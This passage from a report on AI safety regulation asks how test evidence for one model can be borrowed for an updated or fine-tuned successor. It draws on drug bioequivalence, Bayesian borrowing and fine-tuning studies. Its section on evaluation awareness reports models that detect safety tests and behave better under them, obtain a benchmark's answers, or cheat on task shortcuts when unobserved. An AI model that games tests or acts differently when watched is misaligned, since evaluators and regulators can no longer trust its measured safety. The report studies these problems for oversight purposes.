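The margin has to be set by judgement, because statistics can't determine it. In bioequivalence, *General Guidances* describes the acceptable range as a judgement by the FDA's Division of Bioequivalence. A margin of 0.5 points here would let harmful compliance rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent, or by 5,000 answers per million harmful requests. That might be tolerable for insulting emails, but hardly for instructions on making a weapon. A tighter margin requires many more prompts, though. If both models complied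 at exactly 1 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of passing would take about 4,900 prompts per model with a margin of 0.5 points, and about 490,000 with a margin of 0.05 points.

### When nothing fails

For the worst harms, a developer hopes to see no failures at all, and then the formula above breaks down, because it gives an interval of zero width. The 3/*n* rule from earlier covers this case, provided that the tests are independent. Taking logarithms of its equation, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, gives

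n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

E5's safety study of 300 patients has only a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing a harm that affects 1 per cent of patients. But it can't estimate the harm's rate precisely, because a single case among 300 patients is consistent with any true rate from about 0.02 to 1.6 per cent.

To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million uses, a developer would need three million tests without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. An AI developer can run three million prompts, whereas no drug company could enrol three million patients before approval. Even so, this failure rate may not be reassuring, because a service that handles a billion requests a day could meet it and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

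### Giving old tests part of their weight

Suppose A has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, and B has passed 300. B's own tests show only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Counting A's tests in full would lower that bound to 0.03 per cent. Statisticians call this use of older data "borrowing", and most of their methods for it are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each possible failure rate is before the new tests. It then combines the prior with the new results to give an updated distribution, the posterior.

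According to *From priors to performance* (2026), Ibrahim and Chen proposed one of the standard methods, the power prior, in 2000. Its formula is

π(θ | D₀, w) ∝ L(θ | D₀)ʷ × π₀(θ)

where θ is the unknown failure rate, D₀ the old data, L(θ | D₀) the probability of those data if the rate is θ, and π₀ the prior before anyone saw the old data. The weight *w* runs from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which treats them as if they came from the new model. For pass-or-fail tests, each old test counts as a fraction *w* of a new one. If π₀ treats all failure rates as equally likely, and neither model has failed, the 95 per cent upper bound is about

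3 / (w × N₀ + n + 1)

with N₀ old tests and *n* new ones.

| Weight on A's 10,000 tests | Equivalent number of tests on B | Upper bound on B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.74% |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 5,300 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 10,300 | 0.03% |

B's own results are the same in every row. If the safety case requires a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, B passes only if the weight is above about 0.27, so whoever chooses the weight decides whether B passes.

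A high weight on A's tests can also obscure bad results from B. Suppose B fails 3 of its 300 tests. Based on those results alone, its failure rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent. Giving A's tests full weight lowers that upper bound to 0.075 per cent, even though B failed 1 per cent of its own tests. If B's true failure rate were 0.075 per cent, it would fail three or more of 300 tests only about once in 600 tries.

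Dynamic borrowing is meant to prevent this by reducing the weight on old results when new ones disagree with them. A simple version mixes two priors, for example with half the weight on one built from A's tests and half on one that treats all failure rates as equally likely. If B fails three of 300 tests, the weight on A's tests drops from 50 to 0.7 per cent. If B passes all 300, the weight rises to 99.7 per cent, and the upper bound on B's failure rate is 0.03 per cent again. But if B's true failure rate is 0.3 per cent, ten times that bound, it still has a 41 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. Dynamic borrowing therefore protects against obvious differences between two models but does little about a difference that the new tests are too few to reveal.

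Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that best predicts the new data on average:

w = d / (2 × N₀ × D + d)

Here *d* is the number of unknown quantities, which is 1 for a single failure rate, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the old and new models really are. For true rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per cent, D is about 0.00018. The best weight on 10,000 old tests is then 0.22, so they count as much as about 2,200 new ones. More old tests add little, because even a hundred million can't count for more than *d*/2D new tests, or about 2,800.

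That cap is a useful warning to any developer with a huge record on an old model. The formula is harder to use for setting a weight, because it requires knowing how far apart the models are, which is what the developer is testing to find out. Reznik shows that a rough estimate is good enough for prediction. But for a regulator, underestimating harm is worse than overestimating it, and the formula doesn't account for that.

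A developer also can't rely on the data to set the power prior's weight. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen et al., 2023) proves that, for a common family of models, the estimated weight shrinks towards zero if there is any discrepancy between the old and new data, and doesn't settle at 1 even when they are fully compatible. Reznik thinks the shrinking is correct, because if the total worth of the old tests is capped, the weight on them has to fall as their number grows. But Reznik considers the failure to reach 1 a real loss.

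### What the FDA asks of companies that borrow

In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment made from gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial formally borrowed data from an earlier trial. The agency set out general advice in a January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*.

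The draft sets no standard weight for old evidence. The company should explain why it needs to borrow that evidence and fix the prior before the trial begins. It has to review all the relevant evidence, including any that casts doubt on the drug, so that it can't build the prior from only the most favorable studies. It should also simulate what would happen if the new patients responded differently from the old ones, including if the drug didn't work in them. Afterwards it repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors and reports how much the conclusions change.

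B's three failures illustrate the problem the FDA warns about in children's trials. Adult results used at full weight would meet the usual criteria for success before any child had enrolled, and they would often overwhelm the children's data whatever the trial found. The agency suggests a prior centred on the benefit seen in adults but with much more uncertainty around it. It also wants companies to state the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients the borrowed evidence is equivalent to. In the table above, the effective sample size is the weight times 10,000.

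*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) reads the draft more as a demand for explicit justification than as permission to use Bayesian methods. RAPS reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, worried that companies could find parts of the draft too burdensome, including those on priors and borrowing. But most of the burden is paperwork and simulation. An AI developer could meet the central requirement in one sentence by stating the lowest weight at which its claim still holds. For B that weight is 0.27, and reviewers could then argue about whether a test on A is worth at least 0.27 of a test on B.

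### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Engineers often make a looser claim, that the new version is probably no worse than the old. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much this claim supports the case for new safety software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The paper assumes that old system A and new system B do the same job in the same conditions, and that B's tests are independent and representative of real use. The assessor has confidence *c* that B's failure rate is no higher than A's.

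An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior for both failure rates, which few assessors could defend. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every prior that fits the few beliefs the assessor can defend, and report the worst result any of these priors gives. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

If A is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that B is no worse, then before any tests the worst-case expected failure rate for B is

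1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) = 0.1009

or about 10 per cent. Nothing the assessor has said rules out a B that, in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, fails every time. Tests soon exclude anything so extreme. Suppose the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that A's failure rate is 0.1 per cent or lower, and still 90 per cent confident in B. Ten tests without a failure bring the worst case down to 0.51 per cent, and 1,000 bring it to 0.104 per cent.

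After that, further tests barely lower the worst case. Even an unlimited number could not bring it below 0.1 per cent, because the stated beliefs allow A to be exactly that bad and B to be exactly as bad as A. An assessor can remove this floor by justifying some probability that A never fails. If that probability is 50 per cent, 10,000 tests on B bring the worst case to about 0.004 per cent. Assuming A might be perfect may be defensible for a small shutdown system, but not for an AI model that has already complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests.

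Littlewood and colleagues also prove that an assessor who is certain that B is at least as good as A cannot safely use the distribution of A's likely failure rates as the prior for B. That prior is conservative before B is tested, but may not be after B passes tests. For example, B could be exactly as good as A if A is very reliable, and only somewhat better if A is poor. B's failure rate would then be more likely than A's to be middling, and test runs without failures take longer to rule out middling rates than terrible ones. In one of their examples, A's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and B passes 100,000 tests. Their formula for B using A's prior gives an expected 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands, while the worst case is 2.6. AI developers often assume that a newer model is safer than the last, but this result means that even where they are right, the old model's record is not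 a conservative starting point.

The strength of the claim depends on the reason for believing that B is better. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics and software, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, since a small change seldom ruins reliability. Among the reasons they compare, one of the strong ones is that B is A plus an independent safety monitor, so it should fail only where A also fails. There is more doubt if B is A with known bugs removed, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor can estimate that doubt from how often similar repairs have made things worse.

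In AI, adding an output filter without changing the weights resembles adding the monitor. Further training to remove an unwanted behavior looks more like a bug fix, and a developer could estimate *c* by counting how many of its past updates raised the rate of some harm.

### Why test prompts are not a sample of use

All these calculations treat each test as a random, independent draw from the model's future use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains how far language models are from meeting that condition. The failure rate that matters is the average of the model's failure rates on each kind of request, weighted by how often users make that kind of request. The same model can therefore have a different failure rate when the mix of requests changes.

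Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20 per cent of questions about drug doses and never fails otherwise. If such questions make up 0.1 per cent of requests to a general assistant, the model fails on 0.02 per cent of requests. At a pharmacy chain where they make up 5 per cent, it fails on 1 per cent, fifty times as many. On a test set where half the prompts are dose questions, it would fail on 10 per cent. The developer can reweight the test results to match real use, but only if it knows how common each kind of request is, and reweighting can't account for kinds of request that the test set leaves out.

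For the same reason, the number of faults testers find is a poor guide to how often users will meet them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. A hundred such faults would together cause one failure about every 50 years, while a single worse fault may cause one every five years.

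Test prompts also tend to come in families. A developer might write 200 basic requests and generate 50 variants of each, for 10,000 in total. If the model fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others. With *k* prompts per family and a correlation *r* between their results, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*. A correlation of 0.2 makes the divisor 10.8, so the 10,000 prompts count as about 930 independent ones. If the model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.32 per cent instead of 0.03. In the non-inferiority example, the same correction would raise the bound for 10,000 prompts from 0.44 to about 1.0 points, and B would fail the non-inferiority test.

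Grading is another weak point, because other models usually do it at this scale. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, finding none in *n* prompts supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the rate of harmful answers, not 3/*n*.

A developer can reduce these errors with better sampling and grading, but not the error that comes from deliberate attack. Attackers keep trying requests until one works and then share it, so their requests aren't a random sample. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a program that makes a million independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate argument from reliability. Even a perfect sample of ordinary requests would mislead if the model behaved differently in testing than in use.

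## The argument from drugs to AI, premise by premise

Before a developer can give A's tests any weight in B's safety case, it needs a reason to think that the two models are alike in the ways that matter. Drug regulators have rules for deciding this about drugs. The argument for borrowing those rules rests on five premises:

1. A regulator can identify the product and describe how it has changed.
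2. Something measurable lies between the change and the harm, as blood concentration does for drugs.
3. Experts know which factors make a transfer of evidence likely to fail.
4. The product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
5. If an extrapolation is wrong, someone finds out while the harm is still small.

Drugs don't meet these conditions perfectly either. Scientists still disagree about how paracetamol relieves pain, but regulators know a great deal about its safe doses. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who considers complex drugs "similar to black-box algorithms". So a developer's inability to explain a model fully isn't enough by itself to reject the analogy.

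### Identifying the product and the change

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator can then refuse to let it proceed. One condition for such a system is a clear unit to regulate. For drugs this is the molecule, but AI models have no obvious equivalent. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and new scaffolding can change the risk without changing the model. A newly trained model with the same design and data as an old one might not deserve to count as new.

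Evidence is also harder to combine without a clear unit. A regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If the insurer's fine-tune of A causes an incident, it is unclear how much that incident should count against A, or against another company's fine-tune.

Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a digital fingerprint identifies a set of weights exactly, and a developer can also record the filters, instructions and tools that surround them. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that drug law partly created the unit it regulates, through categories such as "New Molecular Entity". An AI law could likewise define its unit as the whole system that the customer uses. The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style review fits finished applications better than base models, because nobody can list all of a base model's possible harms in advance.

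Describing a change usefully is harder. A chemist can predict from deutetrabenazine's heavier hydrogen that the body will break it down slowly, but a list of every weight that differs between A and the fine-tune gives a developer almost no help in predicting how the fine-tune will behave. The developer has to describe the training process instead, as the maker of a biological medicine describes its manufacturing process.

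Regulators may not learn that a model has changed. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that is well informed about an original model but never sees the modified one. This is a particular danger when anyone can download and alter the weights. The premise is therefore reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers but much weaker for an open-weight model.

### Looking for an equivalent of exposure

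Blood concentration is useful because a new tablet changes a drug's effect almost only by changing the drug's concentration in the blood, and because the same concentration should have the same effect whichever tablet produced it. An AI equivalent would need both properties.

One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next, then over N tokens

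L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare different developers' models and inform shared safety standards.

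Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In a Chinese article on Anthropic's figures, Jike Manshenghuo (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.90, but also a lower capability score, 137.

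Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found the same problem across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted a line of the form

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

and estimated *c* at 6.9 points a year. Of two models with equal perplexity, the one released a year later would therefore be expected to score 6.9 points higher. That is about half the yearly progress of the best open-weight models. In drug terms, the same blood concentration would have a stronger effect every year.

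Loss would be even less useful for comparing A with C, because developers can train two models on much the same text, get much the same loss, and then reward them for different behaviour.

Benchmarks register the effects of reinforcement learning, but they have other problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to separate them well. More fundamentally, a benchmark score is itself an outcome. A chemistry test is more like a small clinical trial than a blood test, because it directly measures performance on some tasks and does not establish how the model will do on others. A combined index can also stay flat while one dangerous skill improves, and even a perfect measure of capability would not reveal a model's propensities.

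The model's internal activity is a more promising place to look. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from this activity whether a prompt came from a test. The probes scored above 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. When the researchers strengthened or weakened internal signals of this kind, the models' behaviour changed on three tasks, while random changes had no such effect. This is evidence of a causal link between an internal state and behaviour, which pretraining loss can't provide.

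But this part of the study relied mainly on two small models. Across the wider set, the study measured how well models detected tests, how much their behaviour shifted and how easily researchers could control it. These measures were mostly unrelated, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. The probes also have no common unit like milligrams per litre. B learned its internal representations from scratch, so a developer who has located a signal in A must find it again in B and show that it has the same effect there.

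An imperfect intermediate could still be worth using. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields of medicine most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth, rather than survival. But even plausible surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a later large trial of two of them, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

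AI developers could test a proposed intermediate measure in a similar way, by recording it for many model versions and checking whether it predicts how they later behave in use. Until some measure passes this test, developers cannot use the logic of bioequivalence. They are more like a company using read-across, which needs both a reason to expect similarity and tests on the new product itself.

### Knowing what makes a transfer fail

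Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and what it leads to. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone has comparable knowledge of the worst AI risks. Researchers may be unable to assign probabilities to these risks, or even imagine some of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Red teams have a similar weakness, since they tend to look for failures that someone has already thought of.

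That is a strong objection to any list that claims to be complete. E5's sensitivity list is incomplete, since it omits the immune genes behind carbamazepine's skin reactions, but it still helps regulators decide where they need more evidence. An incomplete AI list could do the same, as long as developers still had to do some testing after a reassuring result.

The table below is a proposed AI counterpart to E5's list. It is original to this report, and nobody has tested whether its factors predict failed transfers.

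| Less sensitive | More sensitive | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities far below the threshold of concern | A capability close to the threshold | A small gain could cross it. |
| Several safeguards that fail independently | Safety resting on one safeguard | If the change breaks the only safeguard, nothing else prevents the harm. |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Refusals learned in training | Further training can weaken refusals but can't alter an identity check. |
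| Stable results when testers reword prompts | Results that depend on wording | The old score may reflect the particular prompts. |
| Same behaviour with and without signs of a test | Behaviour that shifts with such signs | The two versions may react differently to the same test. |
| Failures spread across many kinds of request | Failures concentrated in one language or group of users | An average score can hide them. |
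| A person checks each answer before using it | The model acts by itself with many tools | Nobody may notice a changed habit before it causes harm. |
| Similar updates in the past changed little | Similar updates had surprising effects, or there is no record | The developer has less basis for predicting the next one. |

The first row corresponds to the slope of a drug's effect curve. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If one model's success rate on each step rises from 40 to 50 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. If a second model's rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its chance rises from 11 to 35 per cent. Both models improve by the same amount per step, but only the second becomes much more dangerous in absolute terms.

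How large a safety buffer needs to be depends on the pace of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If progress in dangerous capabilities sped up by the same factor, a buffer designed to last a year at the old pace would last less than two months.

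For the row on safeguards, suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests, so that together they miss 0.1 per cent. If a change to the model disables one, the other two together miss 1 per cent. A single safeguard that misses 0.1 per cent gives the same protection at first, but none if the change disables it. In practice the failures will rarely be fully independent, since the same disguise may get a harmful request past several safeguards.

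There is some direct evidence that the problem in the wording row is common. When Nayan and colleagues gave 36 models neutral paraphrases of questions about whether they were under a developer's oversight, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of them. Rewording raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a comparison between two models could change with the phrasing.

### When the model recognises the test

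Patients can tell that they are in a drug trial, and their expectations may affect how they feel, so researchers use placebos and hide who is taking what. An AI model, unlike a tablet, may itself detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

In Nayan and colleagues' study, 24 of 37 open-weight models distinguished records of tests from records of real use better than chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Models can also recognise capability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained its answers, which made the score less trustworthy.

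A model that recognises a safety test can look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that an explicit sign of a safety test made all four models studied refuse more harmful requests, in all six languages. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned a grader, but it fell further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt described the situation as real. For one model, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points.

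OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how models doing long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted results in opposite directions. A regulator therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

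A comparison between two models could survive this problem if both reacted to the test in the same way. If each model's measured failure rate is its true rate in use plus a bias caused by the test, then

measured difference = true difference + (bias of B − bias of A)

Equal biases cancel when two models are compared, just as a volunteer's clearance cancels in a crossover study because the same person takes both tablets. But successive models don't always have equal biases.

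*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Peralice, who calls the experiment very tentative, gave both models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of attempts and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34 per cent. With one added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark, the rates were 53 and 7 per cent. The successor's apparent improvement was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate on obvious traps was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

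Those shifts are far larger than the half-point margin in the earlier non-inferiority example. With biases this large, an estimate of the difference based on even hundreds of thousands of test prompts would be precise but wrong.

A developer also cannot measure the bias once and reuse the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. According to cheema, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

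Developers can measure the bias in every new model by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. The comparison with real use isn't available for B before its release, when the developer most needs it. It also can't settle how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation that hasn't yet arisen in use. This premise is false of at least some current models, and the drug rules contain no remedy because drugs don't have this problem.

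### Catching a wrong extrapolation

Drug companies expose people in stages, starting with a few dozen volunteers, and even after approval doctors usually take up a new drug gradually. An AI developer can release identical copies of a model to millions of users on the same day. A rough estimate of the harm that occurs before someone corrects a mistake is

harmful events = uses per day × failure rate × days until the fix

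Suppose 300 patients a day start a drug that seriously harms one in 100,000, and the regulator takes two years to act. About two patients are seriously harmed in that time. The AI service in the earlier example handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million, so it has 1,000 failures a day. Its developer could act within a day, 730 times faster than the regulator, and still allow far more harmful events, though many would be less serious than a drug injury.

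Staged release reduces the number of uses. If the developer sends only 1 per cent of requests to the new model on the first day, it can expect ten failures instead of 1,000, which may be enough to reveal the fault. It can also switch every user back to the old model within minutes, while patients may keep a withdrawn drug at home for years. AI may therefore have an advantage over drugs when failures are frequent, visible and on the developer's own servers.

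But stages help only if harm has time to appear between them. In the TGN1412 trial, all six men had received the drug before the first reaction. This problem is worse for AI, because an attacker who finds a weakness during a limited release has every reason to keep quiet until the full release. Patients also differ biologically, so a rare drug reaction usually harms only a few of them, whereas copies of a model share the same weaknesses. And a model's first failure could cause enormous harm, if it helps someone carry out a major attack.

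A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Carpenter and Ezell add that harm can begin before release, because thieves could copy and use a shelved model, whereas an abandoned drug poses little comparable risk.

Drug regulators are an imperfect example to follow here. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of follow-up commitments for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 five years later. The AI Now Institute also finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. A developer that justifies extrapolation by promising to monitor the model afterwards would be relying on one of the weaker parts of drug regulation.

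### The cost of testing everything again

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against the kind of caution that doubts about extrapolation might encourage, such as fully retesting every model. The article responds to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, that the government might require proof of safety before the release of advanced models, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and the article cites estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. It also notes that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months.

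The comparison of timescales is slightly unfair, because most of those years are spent on research and trials rather than the regulator's review. Still, a three-month retest would take up a quarter of the life of a model that lasts a year. It could also delay a security fix or occupy testers who could be examining B's new abilities. The article treats these drawbacks as a reason to reject pre-approval altogether, but they are at least as good a reason to want bridging rules, which would let a regulator demand new evidence only for risky changes and otherwise accept the old evidence.

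Such rules might also produce some of the knowledge they currently lack. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that little was known about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies might search harder for an equivalent of exposure if finding one spared them a full retest. But American drug regulation developed slowly. Carpenter and Ezell recount that a 1906 law let the government remove products from the market, that review before sale followed in the 1930s, and that Congress required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Crises drove some of those reforms, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that if the most severe AI harms occurred while regulators were still learning, they could be hard to recover from.

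## Fine-tuned versions of an assessed model

The insurer's fine-tune is the smallest of the three changes to model A. It keeps A's design and nearly all of A's training, and the extra training used only harmless letters about burst pipes and dented cars. If A's safety case covers any new model without further tests, it should cover this one.

Qi and colleagues gave a strong reason for doubt in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general question-and-answer datasets. On average, both models then gave more harmful responses, although the training data were innocuous. Both models are now obsolete, and similar experiments on newer models have had more mixed results.

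### The same training, run five times

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how repeatable the effect is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on each of the same two collections, changing only the random seed between repeats. The seed determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. Including some control runs, this gave 150 checkpoints. Each received 440 harmful requests, and an automated judge counted how many it fulfilled.

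Every model fulfilled substantially more harmful requests after fine-tuning, whichever dataset was used, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, trained with identical settings for four passes through the Dolly dataset, fulfilled 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same copy of a model, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

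A similarity range based on such runs, like the one biosimilar makers base on batches, would exclude very little. If five runs span 9 points, their standard deviation is roughly 4 points, so a range of three standard deviations either side of the mean would be about 23 points wide. Variation between runs matters a great deal if the insurer retrains every month and relies on the first month's results, but less if it releases the exact model it tested, since copies of a file are identical.

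In the control runs, Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on its own answers to the same questions and became only slightly more harmful. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. This is a concern for the insurer, because its letters are new to A.

### Safety scores and the model's job

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers later argued that training settings are chosen too arbitrarily in experiments like this one. They reasoned that a company picks the settings that make a model good at its job, so safety tests should use models trained in that way. The team fine-tuned four models of up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, four of which, such as school mathematics problems, have answers that a program can check. They then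 asked the models 1,840 harmful questions.

Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then declined. The last checkpoint was usually the most accurate, so a company would probably release that one. By that point only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two largest models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had become safer.

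The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the only model they share, Llama-3.2-1B, got worse in both. They don't support a general rule that harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe. They also provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model, which is far bigger than any model they tested.

Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often did the same when asked for help with a crime. They had lost the ability to hold a conversation. Llama Guard, the automated judge, marked many of these replies as unsafe, though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. A second judge, which scored only compliance, sometimes disagreed with Llama Guard even on coherent answers.

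### Fine-tunes that people have published

In both studies the researchers made the fine-tunes themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had already published. They filtered about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models by keyword, then had a language model check how well each one's documentation covered its task, method, data and safety. From these they chose a varied set by hand. The final 14 models included originals as well as derivatives. The table compares the seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B with Meta's instruction-trained version. Scores are in points, and a minus sign means worse.

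| Fine-tune | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |

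Six of the seven fine-tunes got worse at refusing harmful requests, by a median of 2 points across the group, but four of the seven got better at refusing to help with cyberattacks. A developer who knew only that someone had fine-tuned the model could not have predicted either result. In a second group, based on a Qwen model, average safety did not fall, and the main loss was that the fine-tunes refused more harmless requests.

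These averages don't describe public fine-tunes in general, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The scores may also miss some effects of fine-tuning. The "abliterated" model lost less than 2 points, although that name usually means the maker has deliberately removed the model's refusals.

The documentation that comes with a model rarely supplies the missing information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Nearly all had a model card, the standard description page, and 75 per cent of the 500 had fields about safety. But these fields often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without describing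 how anyone had tested it. Many cards also didn't name the other models used to produce training data or feedback. Unlike a drug manufacturer that changes its own process, someone who downloads a fine-tune may not know what the changes were.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* concludes that evaluating a base model reveals little about its derivatives, and even less about derivatives of those derivatives. That is right when someone is trying to remove the safeguards, but it overstates the problem for ordinary fine-tuning, where many of the measured changes were only a few points. The original model's results are a reasonable first estimate for a fine-tune, but the exceptions are large enough that nobody should release one on that estimate alone.

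### Moving safety training into the new model

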